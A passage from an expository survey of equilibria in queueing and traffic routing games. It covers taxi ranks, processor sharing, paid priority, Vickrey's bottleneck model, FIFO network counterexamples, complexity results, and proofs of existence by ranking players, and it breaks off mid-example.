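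The difference matters more when customers depend on each other. *A two-population game in observable double-ended queuing systems*, by Nguyen and Phung-Duc, models a rank where taxis and passengers arrive and leave in pairs as soon as there is one of each. It is a Nash equilibrium for nobody to join the empty rank. Taxis stay away because passengers plan to ignore a waiting taxi, and passengers stay away because taxis plan to ignore a waiting passenger. Following these plans would be irrational, since someone who finds a partner waiting could get the full reward without waiting, but the plans don't lower anyone's payoff because nobody ever waits.

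In an SPE, a passenger who finds a taxi always takes it. A taxi that finds k others ahead can therefore expect to wait for k + 1 passengers, or (k + 1)/λ minutes if λ passengers arrive per minute. This is Naor's calculation with passengers in the role of the server, and it gives a threshold for each side. The SPE is unique apart from ties. Subgame perfection therefore rules out outcomes in which the rank stays empty or its queues stay shorter than in the SPE, not just plans for situations that never occur.

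### Sharing the server

Under processor sharing, the server divides its capacity equally among everyone present, as a computer may do with several jobs. A newcomer slows down the customers already there, so a customer deciding whether to join needs to know how readily later arrivals will join.

Suppose arrivals and services both average one per minute, and customers accept an expected time in the system of at most 1.6 minutes. Consider a customer who finds one other person present. If later arrivals join only when the server is idle, the first departure takes a minute on average and is equally likely to be either of the two. If the other person leaves first, the customer needs another minute on average. The expected time is 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 minutes, so joining is worthwhile. But if later arrivals also join when they find one person present, the expected time rises to about 1.67 minutes, and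 joining is not worthwhile.

If everyone else has a threshold of 1, a customer's best threshold is 2, and if everyone else has a threshold of 2, it is 1, so no pure threshold shared by all customers is an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, a customer who finds one other person joins with probability one half. A customer left alone then needs 1.2 more minutes on average, allowing for newcomers, so someone who joins on finding one other person expects to spend 1 + ½ × 1.2 = 1.6 minutes. This makes customers indifferent between joining and not joining, and so willing to randomize.

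Eitan Altman and Nahum Shimkin studied queues of this kind with identical customers and found a single equilibrium, in which customers use a threshold and may randomize at it. In the example, the equilibrium is unique because each customer is less willing to join when others join more readily, so the best threshold never rises as the common threshold rises. Its graph can therefore cross the diagonal, where the two thresholds are equal, only once. If the graph jumps across the diagonal between two whole numbers, the equilibrium is mixed. The result extends to customers who accept different delays, with one threshold for each type.

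### Paying for priority

If customers can buy priority, the effect is reversed. In *Equilibrium Threshold Strategies*, Hassin and Haviv analysed a model in which every arrival must join either a free ordinary line or a priority line that costs θ. Priority customers go ahead of all ordinary customers, interrupting any who are in service. Each line is FIFO. Waiting costs 1 per minute, and customers see both lines before they choose. A customer with a threshold of n buys priority if they find at least n others.

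A customer who buys priority overtakes the ordinary customers already in the queue and avoids being overtaken by later priority customers. The second benefit grows as more people buy priority, so customers want to do what the others do. Hassin and Haviv call this "follow the crowd", and they call the opposite pattern, which occurs in processor sharing, "avoid the crowd".

Let B = 1/(μ − λ), which is the average time from an arrival at an idle server until the server is next idle. Let E(n) be the expected remaining time of an ordinary customer in position n, with no priority customers present, when everyone uses threshold n. Priority costs 1/μ + θ in total for a customer who finds no other priority customers. For n ≥ 1, it is an equilibrium for everyone to use threshold n exactly when two conditions hold:

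- E(n) is at most 1/μ + θ. Otherwise, a customer who finds n − 1 others would want priority.
- B + E(n) is at least 1/μ + θ. A customer who finds n others would spend B + E(n) in the ordinary line, and would otherwise prefer that line.

For example, let μ = 1, λ = ½ and θ = 2.5, so that B = 2 and priority costs 3.5 in total.

| If everyone buys priority on finding at least | One fewer: cost of the ordinary line | Exactly that many: cost of the ordinary line |
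|---|---|---|
| 1 other | 2 | 4 |
| 2 others | 3.33 | 5.33 |

In both rows, 3.5 lies between the two costs, so both thresholds are equilibria. A customer who finds one other person should buy priority if everyone else would, but not if nobody else would. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which that customer buys priority with probability one third.

Hassin and Haviv proved that E(n) rises by at least 1/μ when n rises by one. The two conditions confine E(n) to an interval of length B so, leaving aside borderline cases, there are at most B ÷ (1/μ) = 1/(1 − ρ) pure equilibria, rounded down, where ρ = λ/μ. With ρ = 0.8 there can be up to five. A pure equilibrium always exists, because the best threshold never falls as the common threshold rises. If we start from the lowest threshold and repeatedly replace it with the best response, the threshold never falls. It eventually stops rising, at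 an equilibrium, because overtaking a long enough ordinary line is always worth θ.

Equilibria without a threshold are possible too, at least if customers can refuse to join. In one example from Hassin and Haviv, a customer who finds one ordinary customer buys priority, but a customer who finds one ordinary and one priority customer joins the ordinary line. This equilibrium depends on exact ties, and any change to the numbers leaves only a threshold equilibrium.

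### Choosing when to arrive: Vickrey's bottleneck

In the models so far, customers arrive at random times. In Vickrey's model, drivers choose when to arrive. *The Bottleneck Model* (Small, 2015) describes it as a standard tool of transportation economics. N drivers want to cross a bridge at the same moment t*, but only s can cross per minute. Each minute of waiting costs α, each minute of crossing too early costs β, and each minute of crossing too late costs γ, with β smaller than α. The model treats the drivers as a continuous flow.

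In equilibrium all drivers have the same cost, which is enough to work out the queue. If a driver who reaches the bridge at time t waits T(t) minutes and crosses early, the cost is αT + β(t* − t − T). This stays the same for successive drivers only if the wait grows by β/(α − β) minutes per minute. For those who cross late, the cost is αT + γ(t + T − t*), so the wait must shrink by γ/(α + γ) minutes per minute. The first and last drivers do not wait at all. One pays only for being early and the other only for being late, and the bridge is in constant use for the N/s minutes between them. The first driver therefore crosses (N/s) × γ/(β + γ) minutes early, and everyone's cost is

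(N/s) × βγ/(β + γ).

Suppose 60 drivers want to cross at 9:00, one can cross per minute, and α, β and γ are 2, 1 and 4. The first driver reaches the bridge at 8:12 and the last at 9:12, and every driver has a cost of 48. Two drivers per minute arrive until 8:36, when the wait reaches 24 minutes and a new arrival crosses at 9:00. After that, one driver arrives every three minutes. Arriving before 8:12 or after 9:12 would cost more than 48, so no driver gains by changing arrival time.

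This is a pure equilibrium, because each driver can stick to one time. The equilibrium determines only the total flow at each moment, as Juneja and Shimkin (2012) note for a similar model, and it does not matter which driver takes which time. Networks of such queues need more advanced existence proofs.

### A few drivers at the bottleneck

In 2005 David Levinson reduced the bottleneck problem to a game in which two atomic drivers each leave early, on time or late. One car can cross per minute, and if both arrive together, each is equally likely to go first. Let E, D and L be the costs of a minute of earliness, waiting and lateness. If the other driver leaves on time, a driver's expected cost is:

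- E for leaving a minute early
- (D + L)/2 for leaving on time, with an even chance of crossing first or of waiting a minute and crossing late
- L for leaving a minute late.

A pure equilibrium exists for all positive values of E, D and L, and its form depends on which of E, L and (D + L)/2 is smallest. If E or L is smallest, one driver leaves early or late, and the other leaves on time and incurs no cost. If (D + L)/2 is smallest, both leave on time and one has to wait. Congestion therefore arises only if the cost of waiting is low enough compared with the costs of being early or late.

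A third driver can remove the pure equilibrium. Take the same costs as in the continuous example, with E = 1, D = 2 and L = 4, and suppose that cars which arrive together cross in random order. The following three arrangements form a loop:

| Two minutes early | One minute early | On time | Expected costs, earliest driver first | Profitable switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 driver | 1 driver | 1 driver | 2, 1, 0 | The earliest driver leaves a minute later, for 1.5 |
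| None | 2 drivers | 1 driver | 1.5, 1.5, 6 | The last driver leaves two minutes early, for 2 |
| 1 driver | 2 drivers | None | 2, 1.5, 1.5 | One of the pair leaves on time, for 0 |

In the second row, the pair occupies the bridge until after the ideal minute, so the driver who planned to be on time waits a minute and crosses late. In every other combination of these three departure times, at least one driver also wants to switch. Earlier or later departures don't produce an equilibrium either, because leaving three or more minutes early costs at least 3 and leaving late costs at least 4, while a driver can always find an unoccupied minute that costs at most 2.

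With E = 1 and L = 4, a pure equilibrium exists only when the waiting penalty D is at most 1/3 or at least 3. If D is at most 1/3, all three drivers can leave together one minute early, with their order in the queue left to chance. If D is at least 3, they can leave in three separate minutes, because the earliest driver would not gain by moving to a later minute and risking a wait. More generally, any number of drivers can spread themselves over the minutes with the smallest penalties for being early or late if D is at least twice the largest of those penalties, since joining an occupied minute carries at least an even chance of waiting.

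For D = 2, there is an equilibrium in which all three drivers randomize in the same way. Let p, q and r be the probabilities of leaving two minutes early, one minute early and on time. Averaging over what the other two may do gives these expected costs:

| Departure | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Two minutes early | 2 + p |
| One minute early | 1 + p² + q + 5q²/3 |
| On time | 6q² + 6r |

The three costs are equal when p is about 0.37, q about 0.61 and r about 0.02. Each driver's expected cost is then 2.37, close to the 2.4 that Vickrey's formula gives for N = 3 and s = 1. If the drivers could agree to take separate minutes, their average cost would be 1.

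*Vickrey's model of traffic congestion discretized* (Otsubo and Rapoport, 2008) develops an algorithm that computes equilibria numerically for a finite number of commuters and departure times, and compares the results with the continuous model. By Nash's theorem, these games always have a mixed equilibrium, but people may not play it straight away. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Bottleneck Congestion and Endogenously Determined Departure Times under Bounded Rationality* (Otsubo, 2024), participants' choices at first deviated from the symmetric mixed equilibrium. Drivers who adjust their times from day to day may not reach an equilibrium either. Satsukawa, Wada and Iryo (2024) point out that others have proved stability under such adjustments for static traffic models, but that it does not always hold for dynamic ones.

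Customers may have to randomize even when they can arrive at any instant. Juneja and Shimkin proved that their arrival-time game, which has finitely many customers and random service times, has no asymmetric equilibrium. The customers therefore cannot settle into different fixed times, as drivers in the continuous model can. The customers' total cost in equilibrium is always more than twice the lowest possible, and the ratio approaches 2 as the number of customers grows.

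*On the Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium in the Bottleneck Model* considers large players, who each schedule a fleet of vehicles, taking into account the delays that these vehicles cause each other. A pure equilibrium may not exist. If one does, identical players may have appreciably different costs, and there can be several pure equilibria in which nobody queues.

Players fix their times in advance in all these bottleneck games, but in *Incentives and Coordination in Bottleneck Models* (Babaioff and Oren, 2018) they watch a FIFO queue and decide when to join. Each time step costs 1 outside the queue and w > 1 in it, and the server handles one player per step. Suppose there are two players, and one who joins an empty queue alone gets through at no cost. If both join at once, one of them, chosen at random, waits a step, so each has an expected cost of w/2. For w below 2, it is an SPE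 for both to join immediately. For w above 2, there is a pure SPE in which one player always joins first and the other waits outside the queue for a step, at a cost of 1.

The rules don't specify which of two identical players should hold back. If both follow the same strategy and w is above 2, they must randomize, each joining with probability √(2/w) at each step until at least one has joined. For w = 8, this probability is ½. Joining then has an expected cost of ½ × 4 = 2. Holding back has a cost of 1 now and, if the other player also holds back, another 2 on average later, so its expected cost is also 1 + ½ × 2 = 2. This is twice the cost to the player who holds back in the pure SPE.

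## How FIFO queues can remove every pure Nash equilibrium

A network of FIFO queues may have no pure Nash equilibrium, even if all players fix their routes at the start. One player can delay a second and so let a third go ahead. If these effects form a cycle among the players, every choice of routes may leave some player wanting to switch.

### Computing travel times from routes

Before we can test a profile for equilibrium, we need each player's travel time. The step from routes to travel times is called network loading. The procedure of Ismaili keeps one upcoming event for each player who is still travelling, and always processes the earliest event next. There are two kinds:

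1. A player reaches a road and joins the back of its queue. The number of players ahead and the road's capacity determine when the player will start along the road.
2. A player starts along a road and leaves its queue. After the transit time, the player reaches the next road of the route or the destination.

If several events have the same time, the procedure handles arrivals before starts, and higher-ranked players before lower-ranked ones. When all transit times are positive, an event at time t can lead to new arrivals only after t. No player added later in the calculation can then take an earlier place in a queue, so each waiting time is final once computed. Each player causes at most two events per road, so 100 players in a network with 50 junctions cause fewer than 10,000 events.

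For example, suppose Main Street leads into Mill Lane, and both have capacity 1 and transit time 1. Players A and B reach Main Street at time 0. A turns off at the end of Main Street, while B continues onto Mill Lane. Player C reaches Mill Lane at time 1 from a side road. A outranks B, and B outranks C.

| | A uses Main Street | A goes another way |
|---|---|---|
| B starts along Main Street | 1 | 0 |
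| B reaches Mill Lane | 2 | 1 |
| C starts along Mill Lane | 1 | 2 |
| B finishes | 3 | 2 |
| C finishes | 2 | 3 |

A delays B by one step and saves C one step, although A and C never use the same road. In a static congestion game with rising costs, a player who joins a road can harm only the others on that road and cannot help anyone.

### Why there is no potential

Rosenthal's potential requires that the order of the players on a road affects nobody's cost. In a queue, the order decides who waits.

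An exact potential is impossible even with a single queue. Suppose two players start together, with player 1 ranked first, and each chooses between a bridge with capacity 1 and transit time 2 and a ring road that always takes 3 steps. Both initially choose the bridge, where their times are 2 and 3.

1. Player 1 moves to the ring road, and player 1's time rises by 1.
2. Player 2 moves to the ring road, and player 2's time rises from 2 to 3.
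3. Player 1 returns to the bridge, and player 1's time falls by 1.
4. Player 2 returns to the bridge behind player 1, and player 2's time stays at 3.

The players are back where they started, but the changes add up to 1 instead of zero. Player 1 can delay player 2, but player 2 cannot delay player 1, and an exact potential requires these effects to be equal.

This game still has a generalized ordinal potential. The potential is the list of player 1's time followed by player 2's, with lists compared at the first entry where they differ. Every improving switch makes the list smaller, because player 2 never affects player 1. The argument works only if influence between players runs one way. In a larger network it may not, because a player may be ahead of another on one road and behind on the next, or may affect the other through third parties.

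Such indirect effects can be surprising. Cao and colleagues give an example with ten players in which the removal of one makes another arrive later. Three of the players matter here, and they have the same destination:

- Player k takes the top path.
- Player i shares the first road with k and then crosses to a middle path.
- Player j takes the bottom path, which i joins at a junction called v₃.

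The other seven players have trivial paths and only create queues. All roads have capacity 1 and transit time 1, and the clock starts at time r.

| | With k | Without k |
|---|---|---|
| When i reaches v₃ | One step later | One step earlier |
| i's arrival | r + 5 | r + 5 |
| j's arrival | r + 5 | r + 6 |

Without k, player i reaches v₃ one step earlier and delays j there. Player i gains nothing, because it then waits one step longer in a queue on the last road. Removing k therefore makes j arrive later and nobody arrive earlier. The routes form a Nash equilibrium both with and without k, so no player can avoid the loss by changing only their own route. The example also shows that indirect effects do not remove equilibria unless they form a loop.

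### The pursuer and the evader

*Atomic routing in a deterministic queuing model* (Werth, Holzhauser and Krumke, 2014) gave a network of FIFO queues with no pure equilibrium. Ismaili presents a version with eight players, who have different origins and destinations. Only player 1, the Pursuer, and player 2, the Evader, have a choice, and each takes either an upper or a lower path. The Pursuer is better off on the same side as the Evader, while the Evader is better off on the opposite side.

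Players 3 to 8 have one path each and pass on delays between the Evader and the Pursuer. Players 3, 5 and 7 do this on the upper side, and players 4, 6 and 8 on the lower side. In ties, the Evader goes first, followed by players 3 and 4, the Pursuer, players 5 and 6, and then players 7 and 8.

Player 3 makes the Pursuer's delay depend on the Evader's choice. If the Pursuer takes the upper path and nobody delays player 3, the two reach the same queue together. Player 3 has the higher rank, so the Pursuer waits one step. If the Evader also takes the upper path, the Evader delays player 3 by one step before player 3 reaches that queue, so the Pursuer arrives first and passes through without waiting.

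Players 5 and 7 link the Pursuer's choice to the Evader's delay. Both pass through a queue that the Evader reaches at time 11 and that releases one player per step. What the Evader finds there depends on whether the Pursuer has held up player 5:

| | Pursuer on the lower path | Pursuer on the upper path |
|---|---|---|
| Player 5 reaches the queue | 9 | 10 |
| Player 7 reaches the queue | 10 | 10 |
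| They leave the queue | 9 and 10 | 10 and 11 |
| Evader leaves the queue | 11 | 12 |

The Evader outranks players 5 and 7, but both of them arrive earlier and so go first.

The total delays are as follows, with the Pursuer's first:

| | Evader: upper | Evader: lower |
|---|---|---|
| **Pursuer: upper** | 12, 13 | 13, 12 |
| **Pursuer: lower** | 13, 12 | 12, 13 |

In every cell, the player with a delay of 13 can reduce it to 12 by changing sides. This is matching pennies again, so there is no pure equilibrium. The two players can take turns improving forever, which also rules out every kind of potential. In the mixed equilibrium, each player tosses a coin to choose a side and has an expected delay of 12.5.

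### Unequal players and different journeys

Hoefer and colleagues found further counterexamples in a slightly different queueing model. Each road serves one player at a time while the others wait. A player of weight w takes a × w minutes, where a depends on the road.

If the players have different weights, three roads are enough to remove every pure Nash equilibrium. Two parallel roads lead from the origin to a junction, and one road leads from there to the destination. All three have a = 1. The players are two lorries, of weights 2 and 3, and the heavier one goes first in a tie.

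| | Heavy lorry reaches the junction | Light lorry reaches the junction | Heavy lorry's total | Light lorry's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same first road | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Different first roads | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 |

If the lorries take separate first roads, the light lorry reaches the junction first and occupies the last road until minute 4, so the heavy lorry has to wait one minute. The heavy lorry can avoid this wait by choosing the same first road as the light lorry and delaying it there. The light lorry then wants to switch to the empty road, after which the heavy lorry wants to follow it again. This cycle doesn't require a third player, because each lorry can delay the other on one of the roads.

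With equal weights, a pure equilibrium always exists if all players share an origin, but may not exist if their origins and destinations differ. Hoefer and colleagues give a counterexample in which three players, each with their own origin and destination, choose between two paths, A and B. Starting with everyone on A, players 1, 2 and 3 switch to B one after another, then switch back to A in the same order, and each of these six moves is a best response. Player 2 copies player 1, player 3 copies player 2, and player 1 does the opposite of player 3. The loop covers six of the eight strategy profiles, and the other two are not equilibria either.

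### Other ways of serving a queue

A different service rule might restore the existence of a pure Nash equilibrium. One option is to give the players a fixed ranking. Whenever a road becomes free, the highest-ranked player waiting there goes next, and a player already on the road finishes without interruption.

If lighter players rank higher, a pure equilibrium exists whenever all players share an origin. For any set of weights and any ranking that places a heavier player above a lighter one, Hoefer and colleagues construct a network with a common origin and destination but no pure equilibrium.

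The construction extends the chase between the two lorries. Any other ranking puts some player k, who has the kth smallest weight, ahead of a lighter player. The network has two stages. The first has as many equal parallel roads as there are players, and the second has k − 1 very slow parallel roads. If the k − 1 lighter players all travel undisturbed through the first stage, they fill the slow roads before player k gets there. Player k therefore prefers to share a first-stage road with a lighter player of lower rank and delay that player. The lighter player then switches to an empty road.

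Even the ranking that favours lighter players no longer guarantees a pure Nash equilibrium when origins differ. Access roads of suitable lengths can delay the lighter players before they reach the main network, recreating the same incentives. With a common origin and destination, improving moves may cycle even though an equilibrium exists. In one game, a player of weight 1 chooses between a route through junction u and one through junction v, while a player of weight 2 chooses between a direct road and a route through v and then u. When the heavy player goes through v and u, the light player moves from u to v. The heavy player then moves to the direct road, the light player returns to u, and the heavy player returns to the route through v and u.

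A pure equilibrium exists for any weights, origins and destinations if higher-ranked players can interrupt lower-ranked ones, pushing them off a road to finish later. Nobody can then delay a player of higher rank, so the list of arrival times in order of rank is a potential. However, the ranking must be the same on every road. In a related model by Farzad, Olver and Vetta, which Ismaili summarizes, players on a road delay only those who rank below them. A pure equilibrium is guaranteed in that model when one ranking covers the whole network, but not when each road has its own.

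Another option is fair time-sharing, which applies processor sharing to every road. On parallel roads this always gives a potential game. Hoefer and colleagues show that in general networks this can fail even for three players of equal weight with the same origin and destination. In their example, three very slow roads leave the origin, so in any equilibrium each player takes a different one. The player on the middle road has no further choice. Player 1 wants to use a later road A only if player 3 stays off another road B, and player 3 wants to use B only if player 1 uses A. This makes player 3 the pursuer and player 1 the evader.

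Hoefer and colleagues left open whether any realistic rule without interruptions guarantees a pure equilibrium in all networks.

Using a random ranking of the players, with every order equally likely, to decide who goes first in every conflict does not guarantee a pure equilibrium either. Pure equilibria exist if all players share an origin and a destination, but some games with several origins and destinations have none.

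### Why a best response is hard to find

In a network of queues, reaching a junction earlier can make you reach the destination later, even if everyone else's route is fixed, because your own movements affect when the others arrive. Standard shortest-path methods may therefore fail to find your quickest route, since they build on the earliest possible arrival at each junction.

An example from Hoefer and colleagues has four players of equal weight who start at the origin at time 0. Player 4, who has the lowest rank, can reach the first junction by a road that takes 4.9 minutes or one that takes 5.1. Player 2 reaches that junction at minute 5, and both then use the same road, which takes a minute and serves one player at a time. Further on, player 2 shares a road with player 3, and player 3 shares the final road, which takes 10 minutes, with player 4.

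| | Player 4 takes the 4.9-minute road | Player 4 takes the 5.1-minute road |
|---|---|---|
| First over the shared road after the first junction | Player 4 | Player 2 |
| Player 2 reaches the road shared with player 3 | 7.9 | 7 |
| Player 3 reaches that road | 7 | 7 |
| Player 3 reaches the final road | 9 | 11 |
| Player 4 reaches the final road | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| Player 4 reaches the destination | 29 | 20.5 |

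Player 4 reaches the first junction 0.2 minutes earlier and gets ahead of player 2, who then arrives too late to hold up player 3. Player 3 reaches the final road just before player 4 and occupies it until minute 19. Player 4 therefore arrives 8.5 minutes later than it would have by the slower road.

The dynamic network congestion games of Bertrand and colleagues don't have this problem, because a player there can't change when the others arrive.

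Ismaili proved that with FIFO queues it is NP-complete to decide whether a player has a route with at most a given delay. The main building block of the proof is a "backfire", which punishes a player x for using two particular roads, a trigger and a later "bomb". It works like a row of dominoes:

1. If x stays off the trigger, a runner passes it on time and makes M other players wait one step each.
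2. Because of that step, each of the M players gets stuck behind a further crowd and reaches the bomb too late to bother x.
3. If x uses the trigger, the runner has to wait behind x and comes too late to stop the M players.
4. They avoid the crowd, reach the bomb just in time to get in x's way, and cause x a long delay.

With this device, Ismaili encodes the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of nodes in a graph that includes at least one end of every link. Player x passes a series of junctions, one for each node, and goes up or down at each. Going up takes one step longer and means that the node is in the set. Every link has a backfire that delays x if x goes down at both ends of the link. For a graph with N nodes, x's shortest possible travel time is 3N plus the size of the smallest cover. In a graph of three nodes linked in a row, the middle node covers both links, so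 x should go up only there, for a total of 10 steps. Going down at all three junctions would take 9 steps if it did not set off a backfire.

Finding a route that is close to the best is also hard. Ismaili shows that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a delay within a factor of about n^(1/7) of the minimum in games with n players. This factor grows slowly, reaching only about 10 with ten million players, but the result rules out any constant-factor guarantee.

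Hoefer and colleagues proved that a best response is NP-hard to find even if all players have equal weight and share an origin and destination. Their proof encodes a logical formula made of clauses, each listing three conditions, at least one of which must hold. For each variable, a low-ranked player chooses between a "true" and a "false" stretch of road. For each clause, a rival will reach the last junction at the same time as this player and go first, unless another player, a helper, delays the rival. The low-ranked player's choices delay some of the helpers. This player gets through without waiting only if at least one helper is on time for every clause, which means that the choices satisfy the formula. A pure equilibrium of these games is still easy to compute, because players can choose one at a time in an order that makes each choice simple.

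Because best responses are hard to compute in general networks, Ismaili doubts that real drivers play them. He instead considers drivers with satellite navigation, who recompute the shortest route at every junction from current queue lengths. They don't predict how queues will change, and may never arrive. In one example, two drivers circle on an inner ring and two on an outer ring, and each can leave only by crossing to the other ring. Whenever a driver could cross, the queue reported there makes the next exit look just as good. If all four keep putting off crossing, they drive round forever. If drivers may not visit a junction twice, they do arrive, but the ratio of their total delay to the lowest possible can grow in proportion to the size of the network and the number of drivers.

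### Checking and finding equilibria

Naming one player and a better route is enough to show that a profile is not an equilibrium, since network loading quickly confirms the saving. No comparably short proof is known for showing that a profile is an equilibrium, which requires that none of the possibly very many alternative routes is better. Ismaili proved that checking whether a profile is an equilibrium is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem where a "no" answer has a short proof. Werth and colleagues had shown this for players who care only about the slowest road on their route, and had stated that the hardness extends to total travel time.

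Deciding whether a game has any pure equilibrium is harder still. It requires deciding whether there is a profile in which no player benefits from switching to any alternative route. Problems of this "there is... such that for every..." form make up Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Ismaili proved that this one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class. The same question for weighted congestion games without queues is only NP-complete, because a proposed equilibrium in those games is easy to check.

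Ismaili's proof combines backfires with the pursuer-evader network. It adds two players who choose before the Pursuer and the Evader are affected:

- The first is indifferent between all routes. At a series of junctions, this player chooses which of two parts of a vertex cover course to close.
- The second is player x, who has to find a quick way through the parts that remain open.

If x arrives after a certain deadline, backfires break the links between the Pursuer and the Evader, who can then stop switching. If x arrives in time, one of them always wants to switch. So if x can meet the deadline whatever the first player does, no profile is an equilibrium, because whenever x is late, it can improve by arriving on time. If the first player can make the deadline impossible to meet, a pure equilibrium exists. Deciding whether there is one therefore means deciding whether every choice by the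 first player leaves x a quick enough route, which is a Π₂ᵖ-complete problem.

Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can determine exactly which networks of FIFO queues have a pure equilibrium. A theorem with conditions that are easy to check must therefore either leave out some networks that have one or apply only to a special class of networks. Ismaili adds that problems at this level of complexity can usually be solved in practice only for instances of size up to about ten.

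### Settling for approximate equilibria

In the pursuer-evader network, a player who switches saves one step out of 13. If players ignored savings that small, every profile would be stable. This suggests looking for approximate equilibria, in which no player can save more than a small amount by switching.

Sering, Vargas Koch and Ziemke (2023), in *Convergence of a Packet Routing Model to Flows over Time*, proved that approximate equilibria exist in a model close to that of Werth and colleagues, even with several origins and destinations. Their model formalizes part of MATSim, a widely used traffic simulator. It differs from the earlier model in two ways. Capacities may be fractions, and a road with a queue carries the unused part over to the next step. Players who reach a road together from different directions take turns entering it, in proportion to their numbers. For example, if four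 cars arrive from road A and two from road B, they may enter in the order A, A, B, A, A, B.

Exact pure equilibria can still fail to exist in this model. But if the routes stay fixed while vehicles become smaller and time steps shorter, the traffic approaches a continuous flow through the same network. Continuous flows have exact equilibria, and vehicles that follow the routes of such a flow can save only a little time by switching routes.

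Wang (2025), in *Atomic Dynamic Routing Games with Multiple Destinations*, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that there is most probably no guarantee of even a reasonable approximate equilibrium if every road follows FIFO and players have several destinations. The two results need not conflict. Sering and colleagues keep the network fixed and let the vehicles shrink, whereas a guarantee for players of fixed size would also have to cover networks built to magnify delays. For instance, a backfire turns a delay of one step into one of M steps.

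Wang partly abandons FIFO by letting a player's destination influence who goes first. A pure equilibrium then always exists, and an efficient algorithm can find one by splitting the game into a series of single-destination games.

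## Existence by ordering the players

A network of FIFO queues always has a pure Nash equilibrium if all players start from the same origin and a fixed ranking settles ties. Hoefer and colleagues prove this by having players choose routes in order of rank so that each player can delay only lower-ranked players, which prevents the players' effects on each other from forming a loop. This order is used only in the proof, and players in the game itself choose simultaneously.

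### Adding players one at a time

Suppose two parallel roads lead from the origin to the destination. Both have capacity 1, and their transit times are 1 and 3. Four players start at time 0, and each chooses a road given the choices of higher-ranked players.

| Player | Arrival by the short road | Arrival by the long road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Short |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Short |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Either (here short) |
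| 4 | 4 | 3 | Long |

The arrival times are 1, 2, 3 and 3. If player 3 took the long road, player 4 would take the short one, and the arrival times would still be 1, 2, 3 and 3. Nobody can arrive earlier by switching roads in either case, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria.

In a larger network, players need to do more than pick a route that currently gets them to the destination as early as possible. Suppose two short roads with transit time 1 and a slow road with transit time 3 lead to a junction. A single street with transit time 1 leads from there to the destination, and every road has capacity 1. Players 1 and 2 take separate short roads and start along the street at times 1 and 2, so player 3 cannot start along it before time 3. Player 3 can take a short road and wait at the junction, or take the slow road and not wait. Both routes lead to arrival at time 4, until player 4 joins by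 a short road:

| Player 3's road | Player 3 reaches the junction | Player 4 reaches the junction | Player 3 arrives | Player 4 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Slow | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

If player 3 takes the slow road, player 4 can overtake. Hoefer and colleagues therefore have each player choose a greedy route, which reaches each of its nodes as early as the player could by any route.

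The proof that this produces an equilibrium is by induction. Suppose that players 1 to i − 1 have chosen greedy routes and that no lower-ranked player can delay them. Their timetable is then fixed, and player i chooses a greedy route given that timetable.

1. Suppose that a lower-ranked player j can delay player i. There must be a first queue in which j gets ahead of i. Since i would win a tie, j must have reached the start of that road earlier than i.
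2. Player i could have followed j's route to that point. Both start at the same origin, and both face the same timetable of higher-ranked players. Player i would therefore have arrived there at least as early as j did.
3. This means that i's route was not the fastest way to that node, which contradicts the choice of a greedy route. So no lower-ranked player can delay i either.

Each player therefore arrives at the time they expected when they chose their route. Switching to another route would not be faster, because lower-ranked players cannot change the timetable of higher-ranked ones and could only delay a player who switched.

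The equilibrium is also strong. If a group of players changed routes together, its highest-ranked member could not gain, because this player already arrives as early as the higher-ranked players' routes allow, and those routes stay the same.

### Why the players need a common origin

The second step of the proof fails if players start from different places. Suppose player 1 needs three steps to reach a road and player 2 starts next to it. Player 2 gets there first despite having a lower rank, and player 1 cannot copy player 2's route. Player 1 may arrive first on another road, so each can delay the other. In Ismaili's network with a pursuer and an evader, such delays create a cycle, so no pure equilibrium exists.

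Different destinations alone do not invalidate the proof, because it compares only how players get to the node where they meet.

The same step fails if players have different weights and heavier ones take longer on each road. A heavy lorry that copies the route of a light one arrives later, even if it ranks higher. If lighter players rank higher, a player who copies a lower-ranked one is never slower, so the proof works.

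### Finding the equilibrium quickly

A player can find a greedy route with a version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. It starts at the origin and repeatedly adds the node that the player can reach soonest from the nodes already added. This works because the timetable of the higher-ranked players is fixed, and because reaching a FIFO queue earlier never means leaving it later. Running the algorithm once for each player gives an equilibrium.

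By the copying argument, a higher-ranked player reaches each node on their route at least as early as any lower-ranked player could. A new player therefore always joins a queue behind all the players already assigned to that road, so the only thing to record for each road is when its next place is free. In the network with two short roads and a slow one, the street's next place is free at time 3 once players 1 and 2 have chosen.

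Finding a best response is nevertheless NP-hard in the same class of games when the other players' routes are arbitrary. In the earlier example with four players, taking the faster road to the first junction made player 4 arrive later, because it put player 4 ahead of player 2. If player 2 had chosen its route greedily, it would have taken that road too, and player 4 could not have got ahead. When players choose greedily in order of rank, they don't have to work out such effects.

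Players can also reach the equilibrium without a coordinator. The highest-ranked player not yet on a greedy route can always find one easily. Hoefer and colleagues suppose that players revise their routes one at a time, that this player switches to a greedy route when their turn comes, and that players already on greedy routes keep them. If everyone gets a turn in each round, n players reach equilibrium within n rounds, even if the remaining players choose poorly in the meantime. If each turn goes to a random player, they need at most n² turns on average.

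### Uniformly fastest routes and endless traffic

Scarsini and colleagues call an equilibrium of this kind a uniformly fastest route (UFR) equilibrium. It is a Nash equilibrium in which no player could reach any node of their route earlier by changing route while the others keep theirs. Some Nash equilibria do not meet this condition. For example, if only players 1 to 3 use the network with the slow road, player 3 can take that road in a Nash equilibrium, because reaching the junction sooner would only mean waiting there. In models with a continuous flow of traffic, the two concepts coincide.

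In the model of Scarsini and colleagues, generations of players keep departing forever, all with the same origin and destination. Players who depart earlier rank higher, and a ranking within each generation breaks ties. Backward induction cannot start because there is no last player. The ordering method starts from the first player instead, and it reaches every player because each has finitely many predecessors. The copying argument still works, since a player who leaves earlier and follows the same route stays ahead. A UFR equilibrium therefore always exists, even if the number of departures varies over time.

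Such a game can have several UFR equilibria with different long-run costs. Suppose two parallel roads have capacity 1 and transit times 1 and 2, and two players depart at every step. The first player takes the fast road. The second can arrive after 2 steps on either road:

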